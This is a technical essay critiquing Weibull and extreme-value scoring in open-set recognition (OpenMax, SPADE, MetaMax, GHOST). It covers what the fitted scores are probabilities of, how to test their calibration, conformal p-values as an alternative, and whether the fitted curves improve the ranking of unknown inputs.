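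## What the fitted score is a probability of

Suppose the Weibull curve fits the 20 largest distances perfectly, and new images lie as far from their class means as training images do. The Weibull score w(d) is then the probability that a known image in the tail lies no farther out than d. Many papers misread it as the probability that the input is unknown.

### Three probabilities for one distance

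We can ask three questions about an input at distance d from a class mean:

- How likely is a tail distance, meaning one beyond the threshold, to be at most d? This is what the fit estimates, and the answer is w(d).
- How likely is the distance of any image in the class to be at most d? If a share k/n of the class lies in the tail, the answer for d above the threshold is 1 − (k/n)·(1 − w(d)).
- How likely is the input to come from an unknown class? This depends on the unknown inputs as well, and the fit uses none.

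For a class of 1,300 images and a tail size of 20, a score of 0.5 means that half of the tail lies farther out. That is 10 images, or 0.77% of the class.

| Weibull score | Training images farther out | Share of the class farther out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.77% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.15% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.077% |

The score also depends on the tail size. For an input at a distance that 10 of the 1,300 images exceed, a perfect fit gives a score of 0 with a tail size of 10, 0.5 with a tail size of 20, and 0.9 with a tail size of 100. The input and the class are the same in all three cases, so the score cannot be the probability that the input is unknown.

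Statisticians who fit tails normally keep the factor k/n, the estimated chance of passing the threshold, but OpenMax leaves it out. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) calculates the chance of exceeding a high value by multiplying the chance of passing the threshold by the GPD's estimate of the chance that a value past the threshold also exceeds the high value. *permApprox* (2026), a method for tests that compare a statistic with its values on shuffled data, multiplies the same two factors.

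Other recent papers interpret their fitted curves as OpenMax does. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) fits a Weibull curve to the largest distances from a class mean, calls the curve's height a "rejection probability", and describes the procedure as estimating the probability that a sample belongs to the unknown category. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* instead uses the distance to a training point's neighbours and defines the smallest curve height over all classes as "the probability of x being an OOD sample", where OOD (out-of-distribution) means that x does not come from the training distribution.

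That second definition is also ambiguous. The paper introduces its curve as the limiting distribution of the maximum of many distances, but estimates it by fitting a GPD to the distances above a threshold. If the curve describes the maximum of 1,000 known distances, a height of 0.5 at a given distance means that about 0.07% of known distances are larger. If it describes the exceedances over a threshold that 10% of known distances pass, the same height means that 5% are larger. The two percentages differ by a factor of about 70, and neither is the probability that x is out-of-distribution.

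### What Bayes' rule needs

Let π be the share of unknown inputs among all the inputs a system receives. Let f(d) be the density of known inputs' distances at d, and g(d) the density of unknown inputs' distances. Bayes' rule gives

P(unknown | d) = π·g(d) / (π·g(d) + (1 − π)·f(d)).

A good tail fit supplies f(d), which is k/n times the slope of the Weibull curve. It supplies neither π nor g(d).

It is easier to see how much these matter by counting all the inputs at distance d or beyond. Let d be the distance where w = 0.5, which 0.77% of known inputs exceed, and suppose that 30% of unknown inputs exceed it too. Among 10,000 inputs of which 1% are unknown, about 76 known and 30 unknown inputs lie beyond d, so 28% of the inputs beyond d are unknown. If half of the 10,000 are unknown, about 38 known and 1,500 unknown inputs lie beyond d, so 97.5% are unknown. The table repeats the calculation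 for unknown classes at other distances, with a Weibull score at d of 0.5 in every cell.

| Share of unknown inputs beyond d | Chance that an input beyond d is unknown, if 1% of inputs are unknown | The same, if 50% are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77%, the same as for known inputs | 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 72% |
| 30% | 28% | 97.5% |
| 90% | 54% | 99.2% |

For an input exactly at d, the chance of being unknown is normally lower than these figures, because the table also includes inputs much farther out, where a larger share are unknown.

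We can sometimes estimate π from past use of a system, but g(d) is harder to estimate because unknown classes are by definition the ones nobody has collected. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a different test for out-of-distribution inputs, acknowledges that the test cannot control how many such inputs it misses without an assumption about how they relate to the known ones. To calculate a miss rate, the paper assumes that the unknown inputs follow a normal distribution with a particular spread after a transformation.

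Bendale and Boult declined to use an absolute threshold on the Weibull score because they saw part of this problem. They add that nobody can optimise a threshold over the space of unknown unknowns by experiment. They are right if the threshold is on the probability that an input is unknown. But known images are enough to set the threshold they had in mind, which would leave 90% of the training data with almost no chance of rejection.

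Their caution also applies to the threshold ε in OpenMax's last step. They suggest choosing ε by the same grid search as the tail size, so the best ε depends on the mixture of known and unknown images in the search. Unknown or fooling images made up 37.5% of their 80,000 test images. A system where 1% of inputs are unknown would need a different ε.

### Where the probabilistic reading of OpenMax ends

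OpenMax multiplies w by a rank factor, uses the result to move activation to the "unknown" class, and applies softmax. The factor is 1 for the top-ranked class, so w is still a share of the tail. For the second class the factor is 0.9, and 0.9w is not the probability of any event.

The next step multiplies an activation by 1 minus this score. Activations are not probabilities and can be negative. If a revised class has an activation of −2 and a score of 0.9, its activation rises to −0.2, so being far from the class makes the input more likely to be assigned to it. The activation of the "unknown" class falls by 1.8 in the same step.

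Softmax then turns the revised activations into numbers that sum to 1, but these depend on an arbitrary constant. Take a network with three classes and add 10 to all of its outputs. Softmax ignores such a shift, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer either version. The Euclidean distances to the class means don't change either, because the means shift by the same amount, and so the Weibull curves and scores stay the same. Suppose an input has outputs of 2, −3 and −3 in the first version, a Weibull score of 0.5 for the top class, and only that class gets revised:

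| | Outputs 2, −3, −3 | Outputs 12, 7, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability of the top class | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Activations after OpenMax's revision | 1, −3, −3 | 6, 7, 7 |
| Activation of "unknown" | 1 | 6 |
| OpenMax probability of "unknown" | 49% | 13% |
| OpenMax probability of each other class | 0.9% | 37% |

An offset of 10 is large, but smaller ones have the same kind of effect. Bendale and Boult's ImageNet system averages ten such probabilities, one for each crop of the image, to get its final figure, but the average still depends on the offset. The calculation also does not include π, so OpenMax gives the same probability of "unknown" whether unknown inputs are rare or common.

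The theorem that OpenMax limits open space risk doesn't help establish what the fitted score is a probability of, since its proof uses only the fact that the Weibull curve rises with distance.

### How to test calibration

We can test the score's two possible readings separately. The first is about known inputs. We convert w into a false rejection rate, p = (k/n)·(1 − w), which estimates the share of known inputs at least as far out as the one being scored. If the estimate is right, 1% of new known inputs will have p at or below 0.01, and 0.01% will have p at or below 0.0001.

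The ImageNet validation set would be large enough for this test. AlexNet labels about 28,500 of its images correctly, so about 285 of them should have p at or below 0.01, give or take 17, and about 3 should have p at or below 0.0001. If distances on new data were 10% longer, as in the earlier example with 100 directions, those counts would be about 5,400 and 400 instead.

A fuller version checks every level at once. If p is right, its values for known inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, so a plot of the share of inputs with p ≤ t against t follows the diagonal. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) makes this check on simulated particle physics data and treats departures from the diagonal of order 1/√n, for n reference values, as sampling noise.

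*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) shows that testing more inputs does not remove the noise when all the p-values come from one fixed reference sample. The p-values share that sample's errors, so their plot stays off the diagonal. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) calculates the effect on Fisher's method, a standard way to combine many p-values into one test. With three times as many test inputs as reference values, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 20.5% of the time. Anyone who tests a Weibull fit on many new images has to allow for this, or a correct curve will look wrong.

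The other reading, that w is the probability that an input is unknown, requires a mixture of known and unknown inputs. We would group the inputs by score and measure the share of unknown ones in each group. The result holds only for that mixture, since the share at a score of 0.5 can be near 1% in one mixture and near 99% in another.

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, ran the nearest published test of OpenMax. They trained networks on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and tested them on all ten, over five random splits. Their main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides all activations by one number chosen on held-out data. The results for a ResNet were:

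| | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification, all classes known | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| Four unknown classes, threshold on the largest probability | 0.346 | 0.230 |
| Four unknown classes, OpenMax | 0.335 | 0.197 |

Lyu and colleagues concluded that OpenMax improved accuracy but did not obviously improve calibration. They repeated the test with two other networks and with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Before temperature scaling, OpenMax had a lower ECE in two of the six combinations of network and dataset and a higher ECE in the other four. Its Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, was worse in all six.

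The Brier comparison is hard to interpret. Lyu and colleagues estimate the probability of "unknown" as the product of 1 minus each known class's probability. If six such probabilities sum to 1, the product is at most about 33%, so even a network that assigns equal probability to all six classes for an unknown image gets a poor Brier score.

The ECE results are evidence against reading OpenMax's output as a probability, at least for these small image sets, but they don't test the Weibull curve. ECE is computed on the final confidence, after the rank factors and softmax, and much of the error comes from mixing known and unknown classes in the test set, where four of the ten classes are unknown. A curve with exactly the right false rejection rate at every level could still produce an ECE of 0.3.

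The same three researchers then built their own Weibull method, MetaMax (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022). It fits the curve to a class's non-match activations, the outputs that the class's training images produce for all the other classes, so it needs no class mean or distances. The paper is subtitled "Improved Open-Set Deep Neural Networks via Weibull Calibration", but it does not compare MetaMax with conventional calibration methods, on the grounds that they assume all classes are known and that the earlier test found they perform poorly with unknown classes. It reports AUROC and F-measures. The earlier test also found OpenMax poorly calibrated, which was an equally good reason to check MetaMax's own probabilities.

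Even methods with an explicit false rejection rate have not been checked this way. Vignotto and Engelke set the cut-offs of their GPD and GEV classifiers to reject a chosen share of known inputs, but they report AUROC and F-measures, not how many known test inputs the classifiers rejected. In their test on letters, they replaced these cut-offs with the rule that Rudd and colleagues devised for the Extreme Value Machine, so that experiment did not use their control over false rejections. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* also evaluates its detector by AUROC and FPR95.

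### Counting held-out distances instead

We can get a valid false rejection rate without any model of the tail. Measure the distances of m held-out known inputs that played no part in training the network or computing the class mean. For a new input at distance d, compute

p = (1 + number of held-out distances at least d) / (m + 1).

This is the conformal p-value. If the new input is known and comes from the same source, and there are no ties, its distance is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking. So p is equally likely to be 1/(m + 1), 2/(m + 1), ..., 1, whatever the distribution of the distances. If we reject inputs with p ≤ 0.05, we reject at most 5% of known inputs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package that uses this rule for scores where, as with distances, larger values mean stranger inputs.

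The rule is nearly exact as well as safe. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives both a lower and an upper bound on the true rate. For m = 50 and a level of 5%, that rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. The 1 in the p-value's numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input whose distance exceeded every held-out distance would get a p-value of 0, which no finite sample can justify.

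The held-out inputs should match how the classifier will use the distances. For OpenMax, the natural reference set for a class is every held-out known input that the network assigns to it, correctly or not. The guarantee then covers the known inputs that the network assigns to that class, but not inputs from a new camera or place, because those don't come from the same source as the held-out inputs.

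The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out sets, so the rejection rate for a single set can differ from it. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) measured this variation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. They split about 530,000 extra SVHN images into 53 sets of 10,000, used each in turn as the held-out set with a level of 10%, and counted rejections among the remaining images. The Weibull methods lack this kind of test. The rejection rates varied around 10% as theory predicts, with a theoretical standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. At very small levels, the p-values from a single set could be clearly too optimistic.

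With 50 held-out inputs the variation is much larger. If we reject any input beyond all 50 distances, the average false rejection rate is 1/51, or 1.96%, but for about 8% of held-out sets the true rate exceeds 5%. That would be nearly 80 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. We can be 90% confident that the true rate is below 4.5%. Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values that are valid for a given held-out set with a probability the user chooses, but tests that use them detect fewer outliers.

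Conformal p-values describe only known inputs, so they don't give the probability that a particular input is unknown. For a large batch, though, they can limit the share of known inputs among the rejected ones, which is close to what users want. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share on average. To keep it below 10% in a batch of N inputs, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most 0.1·r/N, and rejects the inputs with the r smallest p-values. It doesn't require π, because a batch with many unknown inputs has many small p-values, which raises the cut-off.

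### The one job left for extreme value theory

With m = 50 held-out distances, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/51, or 0.0196, so no input, however far away, can justify rejection at the 1% level. Rejection at that level requires at least 99 held-out distances, and rejection at the 0.1% level requires at least 999. Pasche and colleagues describe the same limit for prediction intervals, which become infinitely wide when the required error rate falls below 1/(m + 1).

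This matters most when unknown inputs are rare. With 50 held-out distances, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure above can't reject anything unless it rejects at least 19.6% of the batch. It works well if half the batch is unknown and far away, but it rejects nothing if 1% is unknown, even if those inputs all lie far beyond the known ones.

Rescaling the held-out distances and pooling them across classes, as in the previous section, allows smaller p-values, down to 0.00002 with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The overall false rejection rate remains valid even if the classes have different tails, but some classes may have much higher rates than others. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) studies the harder case of a category with only k examples of its own, which allow steps no finer than 1/(k + 1). It examines how many other, independent categories are needed to guarantee a threshold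 for that category.

The other way is to extrapolate, which extreme value theory allows and counting does not. Pasche and colleagues fit a GPD to the largest held-out scores and read the cut-off from the fitted curve. They warn that this cut-off can be too low in finite samples, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. If the true cut-off for an error rate α₁ lies below that upper end with probability at least 1 − α₂, a new score lies below that upper end with probability at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂). For an overall error rate of 0.1%, α₁ and α₂ can each be about 0.05%. They apply this to flood forecasting, but the argument works for any score, including a distance in feature space.

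The guarantee is weaker than the conformal one because it holds only if the confidence interval is right, which depends on how well the GPD describes the tail. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026), on classifiers that must almost never miss a positive case, makes the same distinction. Estimating error rates of order 1/N from N examples may need no extrapolation, but estimating lower rates does. With between 25 and 500 such examples per dataset, the paper treats the lower rate as a guide for choosing a method and a threshold, not as a rate the classifier must achieve.

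Extrapolation is very unreliable for a single class with 50 held-out images. Suppose the tail is exponential and we fit a GPD to the 10 largest distances to find the cut-off for a 0.1% false rejection rate. If the estimate of ξ is one standard error too low, with the matching error in the scale, the true rate is about 0.7%. If it is one standard error too high, the true rate is about 0.002%, and the system will accept many unknown inputs that the correct cut-off would reject. An estimate of ξ below 0 also gives the fitted distribution a finite endpoint, so any input beyond it gets a p-value of exactly 0.

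OpenMax hardly uses this ability to extrapolate. With 20 tail distances, we can read any score up to 0.95 from the sorted list, in steps of 0.05, without fitting a curve. We need the Weibull curve only beyond the largest training distance, and by then OpenMax has already removed about 95% of the top class's activation.

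## Whether the fit improves the ranking of inputs

A Weibull score that is not an accurate probability can still rank inputs well, placing most unknown inputs above most known ones. A good ranking is often enough, because the system's operator can set the cut-off afterwards using known inputs. But if a method passes only one distance through one fitted curve, the curve cannot improve the ranking.

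### One distance and one curve

Let d_u be the distance of an unknown input, d_k the distance of a known one, and h any strictly increasing function. Then h(d_u) > h(d_k) exactly when d_u > d_k, so applying h doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on these comparisons. This holds whether h is a Weibull, generalized Pareto or normal distribution function. FPR95 stays the same too, because a cut-off at d becomes one at h(d) and the same inputs pass it.

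A fitted curve can still change AUROC by creating ties, because the Weibull score is 0 at every distance below the curve's starting point. Suppose 98% of known inputs and half of the unknown ones lie below that point. Then 49% of all pairs of a known and an unknown input have both members below it, and the fit turns all of these pairs into ties. If the raw distance ranked 80% of them correctly, AUROC falls by 0.49 × 0.3, or about 0.15, because it counts a tie as half right. Ties can also occur at the top of the curve, where scores round to exactly 1.

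### Several classes on a common scale

Fitting a separate curve for each class can change the ranking. Suppose distances in class A average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and distances in class B average 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The network assigns one input to A, at a distance of 15 from A's mean, and another to B, at a distance of 22 from B's mean. For the Weibull scores in the table, both classes have 1,224 images and normally distributed distances. Each curve is an exponential (a Weibull with κ = 1) that starts at the threshold and has the correct average exceedance for the 20 largest distances.

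| | Input assigned to A | Input assigned to B | Which looks more like an unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 15 | 22 | The input assigned to B |
| Distance divided by the class average | 1.5 | 1.1 | The input assigned to A |
| z-score (standard deviations above the class average) | 5 | 0.5 | The input assigned to A |
| Weibull score | 0.9997 | 0 | The input assigned to A |

The Weibull scores reverse the ranking by raw distance, but so do the two simpler scores. The reversal comes from putting the classes on a common scale, not from the shape of the Weibull curve.

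Putting distances on a common scale doesn't always raise AUROC. Suppose half of the known inputs come from A and half from B, and every unknown input lies 24 from the mean of the class that the network assigns it to. Raw distance gives an AUROC of 0.92, because 24 exceeds practically every distance in A and 84% of those in B. Z-scores raise the AUROC to almost 1 if the network assigns all the unknown inputs to A, but lower it to 0.84 if the network assigns them all to B. The second case is plausible if the network tends to assign unknown inputs to widely scattered classes.

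A Weibull curve could rank inputs better than a z-score if the classes have tails of different shapes. In a class with normally distributed distances, about 0.6% of inputs lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average distance. In a class with exponentially distributed distances, 1.8% lie more than 3 standard deviations above it. An input with a z-score of 3 in the exponential class is therefore less unusual than one with a z-score of 2.5 in the normal class, but ranking by z-score treats it as more unusual. A curve that captured both tails would rank the two inputs correctly.

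The drawback is a noisier estimate of scale. The scale of an exponential fit to 20 exceedances has a standard error of 22%, compared with 2% for the standard deviation of 1,224 normal distances. An input that is five mean exceedances above the threshold could easily appear to be 4.1 or 6.4 above it. These errors differ between classes, which changes the order in which inputs are ranked.

### SPADE and plain nearest-neighbour distance

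SPADE, the detector from *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, allows a fairly direct comparison between distances with and without fitted curves. It scales each activation vector from the network's penultimate layer to length 1. Within each class, it measures the distance from every training image to its k-th nearest neighbour, keeps the distances above a threshold and fits a GPD to them. This follows the exceedance theorem more closely than OpenMax does. For a new input, SPADE measures the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in each class and takes the smallest curve height as the score, so an input looks unknown only if it is extreme for every class.

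One of the two claims behind "provably" in the paper's title concerns a version of SPADE that rejects an input when the curve for its predicted class exceeds 1 − τ. The claim is that this version will reject samples from outside the training distribution with probability 1 − τ. But the curves describe only known inputs, so they can control the false rejection rate but not the share of unknown inputs rejected.

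The other claim is a theorem about adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make the network mislabel them. Suppose an alteration of size ε moves an image from class c to class c′, and the network's activation vector moves by at most K times the size of the alteration. If SPADE accepts the altered image, its vector lies within the cut-off distance q of a training image of class c′. The original image's vector then lies within Kε + q of that training image. If images of the two classes are at least Q apart with probability 1 − τ, it follows that with the same probability

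ε ≥ (Q − q)/K.

SPADE therefore rejects any smaller alteration that changes the label, with probability at least 1 − τ. This guarantee requires a finite K and correct values of q and Q, which in practice come from fitted curves. Q also has to hold for the closest pairs of images, since the training image in the proof lies near the altered image. The paper's printed formula for the distribution behind Q describes a random pair instead.

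For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the paper estimates K near training images at about 14 to 16. For one representative image, this gives a bound on ε of about 0.0017, while the paper's main tests used alterations of 0.001 to 0.004. The supplement also has a theorem about altered images from unknown classes, but it requires the distribution of distances between unknown and known images, which the paper estimates from datasets that stand in for the unknown classes, such as SVHN.

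Neither claim implies a better ranking. The table shows AUROC, in percent, for a ResNet trained on ImageNet and tested on five sets of unknown images. SSB-hard and NINCO are the sets most similar to the training classes.

| | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImages-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 61.91 | 77.99 | 85.26 | 95.86 | 85.79 |
| Plain nearest-neighbour distance | 62.80 | 79.30 | 84.62 | 96.06 | 86.38 |
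| Largest softmax probability | 72.53 | 80.66 | 87.78 | 82.81 | 85.21 |

The plain distance did better than the Weibull fit on four of the five sets, and by 0.5 points on average over all five. Its FPR95 was also lower on every set, by 1 to 2.5 points. The largest softmax probability, which uses neither distances nor fitted curves, beat both methods on three sets.

The paper suggests that SPADE loses accuracy because each curve uses the images of only one class, which is 10 to 100 times less data than the plain distance uses. But the two methods also search for neighbours differently. The plain method searches all the training images together, while SPADE searches each class separately. If an input's k nearest neighbours all belong to one class, the smallest of SPADE's per-class distances equals the plain distance, so only the curves can change the ranking of such inputs. If the neighbours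 come from several classes, the search can affect the ranking too. Running SPADE's search without its curves would separate the two effects.

The differences were also small on the CIFAR datasets, where SPADE scored higher in three of the four comparisons. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, SPADE reached 90.85% against 90.70% on similar unknown images and 93.44% against 93.11% on very different ones. With CIFAR-100, it reached 80.70% against 80.32% on similar images and 81.95% against 82.64% on very different ones.

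SPADE had its clearest advantage when the researchers discarded most of the CIFAR-100 training images. Its AUROC and FPR95 stayed stable, while the plain distance became much worse, especially on unknown images that resembled the known ones. This stability is useful because searching a smaller reference set takes less computation. The paper attributes it to the fitted curves, whose ξ and scale changed little with the sample size.

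However, the experiment doesn't show that the curves are responsible. The sampling ratios go down to about 1%, which leaves about five images in each CIFAR-100 class, too few to estimate a tail. The per-class search could also explain the result. If k stays fixed while the reference set shrinks, the k-th nearest image overall soon comes from a different class, and its distance is then a poor indicator of whether the input belongs to any class. Searching within each class avoids this problem with or without a curve.

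### Early results for OpenMax and MetaMax

OpenMax clearly improved on softmax in Bendale and Boult's original tests. Of 80,000 test images, it classified 3,450 more correctly than softmax with its best threshold (4.3% of the test set) and 9,847 more than the network without any rejection (12.3%). Its F-measure was 0.595, against 0.407 for the 1-vs-set machine, an earlier open-set method trained on the same activations.

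These comparisons show that distance from a class mean adds useful information to softmax, but they don't isolate the effect of the Weibull fit. Half of the unknown images were fooling images, which OpenMax rejected especially well. Bendale and Boult explain that such images raise the activation of one class without raising those of related classes, which puts them far from the class mean. Any score that rises with distance should therefore help detect them.

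*Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty* (Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues, 2019) has the same problem. The paper fits Weibull curves to the largest 5% of each class's cosine distances and compares the resulting scores with the entropy of the network's predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. Both cut-offs accept 95% of known validation images. For an ordinary classifier trained on pictures of clothing, the Weibull scores rejected 63% of handwritten digits and entropy rejected 38%.

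Mundt and colleagues' results contain exceptions to their claim that the Weibull approach did better in all cases. For the ordinary classifier trained on MNIST digits, entropy rejected 91.1% of CIFAR-10 images and the Weibull scores rejected 87.6%. The researchers did not test the distances without the Weibull fit, so their gains could come entirely from using distance instead of entropy.

MetaMax, a method by Lyu and colleagues, fits each class's Weibull curve to the q largest non-match activations instead of to distances. At test time, it uses the curves to revise the top activations except the highest, and moves the amount it removes to an "unknown" class. Across five random splits, its AUROC was 0.997 on MNIST, 0.977 on SVHN, 0.938 on CIFAR-10 and 0.846 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

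The supplement compares F-measures for softmax, OpenMax and MetaMax on three networks. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, they were 0.547, 0.669 and 0.711, and MetaMax also scored highest on every other network and dataset. The softmax baseline seems to have been weak, however. Its ROC curve for the unknown class lay on the diagonal, so it separated unknown inputs no better than guessing, whereas thresholding the largest softmax probability normally does better.

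The most informative evidence on whether the curve helps comes from Lyu and colleagues, who varied q, the number of activations in each fit, from 2 to 30 on CIFAR-10. AUROC moved only from 0.93883 to 0.93872, and the F-measure stayed at 0.711. Two values can't accurately determine the shape of a tail, so if a curve fitted to two values ranks inputs as well as one fitted to 30, the ranking must come almost entirely from the activations. Lyu and colleagues instead present the result as evidence of robustness.

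### Larger benchmarks

Bisgin and colleagues tested OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine on subsets of ImageNet with a ResNet-50. In their first protocol, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown ones are distant categories such as vehicles and food. The harder second protocol has some dog breeds as known classes and other four-legged animals as unknown ones. The simplest baselines were the largest softmax probability and the largest activation before softmax. The table gives the AUROC on unknown classes for ordinary and entropic training. Entropic training uses images from extra classes to teach the network to spread its probability evenly when an image fits no known class.

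| | Distant unknowns, ordinary training | Distant unknowns, entropic training | Similar unknowns, ordinary training | Similar unknowns, entropic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.881 | 0.966 | 0.773 | 0.818 |
| Largest activation | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| OpenMax | 0.920 | 0.954 | 0.759 | 0.827 |
| Extreme Value Machine | 0.916 | 0.919 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

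The largest activation beat OpenMax in all four columns. It also beat OpenMax in both protocols with a third training method, which adds an output for a "garbage" class. The largest activation has no settings to tune, while Bisgin and colleagues searched 96 combinations of settings for OpenMax. For the ordinarily trained networks in the table, their search selected a tail size of 1,000, which covers most of the images in a class, so even OpenMax's best results didn't come from fits to extremes.

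OpenMax compares better when a system can accept only very few unknown inputs. With ordinary training and distant unknowns, when each cut-off lets through 0.1% of the unknown images, OpenMax accepts and correctly labels 28% of the known images, against 14% for the largest activation and 8% for the largest softmax probability. With similar unknowns, OpenMax scores 8% against 4% for the largest activation at the 0.1% level, but 17% against 28% when 1% of the unknown images may pass. Bisgin and colleagues prefer this measure and advise strongly against AUROC, because AUROC ignores whether the system labels the accepted images correctly.

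The advantage at strict cut-offs is the best evidence for OpenMax from this benchmark. But it is not evidence for the Weibull curve, because OpenMax's final probability combines activations, distances and softmax, and the baselines use no distances.

The benchmark also contains tied scores. Bisgin and colleagues explain that some methods produce many scores that equal 1 to any reasonable precision, so no cut-off can reach a low rate of accepted unknown images. The Extreme Value Machine with entropic training and similar unknowns has no result at a rate of 0.1% or even 1%.

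Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) abandon the Weibull fit in *GHOST*, even though one of them, Terrance Boult, co-authored OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine. They give three reasons from practical experience: fits to a few extreme values are sensitive to outliers and mislabelled images, the settings take a lot of work to tune, and reducing thousands of features to one distance requires choosing a distance measure.

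GHOST computes the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of each feature j over a class's correctly classified training images. For a new input with features φ_j, it takes the class with the largest activation v and computes

s = Σ |φ_j − μ_j|/σ_j and score = v/s.

A low score suggests an unknown input. On a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, GHOST's AUROC on NINCO was 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the largest softmax probability and 0.79 for the largest activation. On a harder set of classes from the full ImageNet collection, the AUROCs were 0.81, 0.75 and 0.71, in the same order. GHOST performed worse on DenseNet-121, an older network.

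Rabinowitz and colleagues justify the z-scores by hypothesizing that each feature is normally distributed within a class. They tested this on 1.28 million combinations of class and feature from the transformer and rejected normality for 2.79% of them, which they call consistent with 95% confidence. But they used Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false rejection to 5%, so if every feature were normal, they should usually have found no rejections, not about 36,000. The ranking doesn't depend on normality, because dividing by the standard deviation puts features on a common scale whatever their distribution.

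GHOST's results therefore support scaling by class, but they don't show that z-scores beat Weibull scores. Rabinowitz and colleagues left OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine out of their comparison, citing the benchmark by Bisgin and colleagues as evidence that simple baselines do better. GHOST also differs from OpenMax in more than the distribution it fits, since it scales each feature separately and divides the activation by the result.

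### An experiment that isolates the curve

None of these papers replaces the Weibull curve with an empirical distribution, a z-score or another curve while keeping everything else the same, though such an ablation may exist elsewhere. The closest work discussed earlier is Scheirer and colleagues' comparison of Weibull, reversed Weibull and GEV fits, which used face recognition scores rather than distances in a deep feature space.

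The experiment would be cheap, because it needs no retraining. With one frozen network and one set of distances to class means, we would rank the same test images by four scores:

- the raw distance
- the z-score within the predicted class
- the share of the class's training distances that are smaller
- the Weibull score

Replacing the raw distance with the z-score would show how much a common scale improves the ranking, and replacing the z-score with the Weibull score would show how much modelling the tail adds. The share of training distances smaller than the input's assumes no curve, but it gives the same score to every input beyond the farthest training image. If the Weibull score ranked inputs better than this share but no better than the z-score, the curve would be useful only for breaking those ties.

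All four scores would have to be compared on the same test images, since the differences between them may be small. When Rabinowitz and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images, the AUROC of a single method had a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.013 between draws. SPADE's average deficit of 0.5 points (0.005) is at the lower end of that range.
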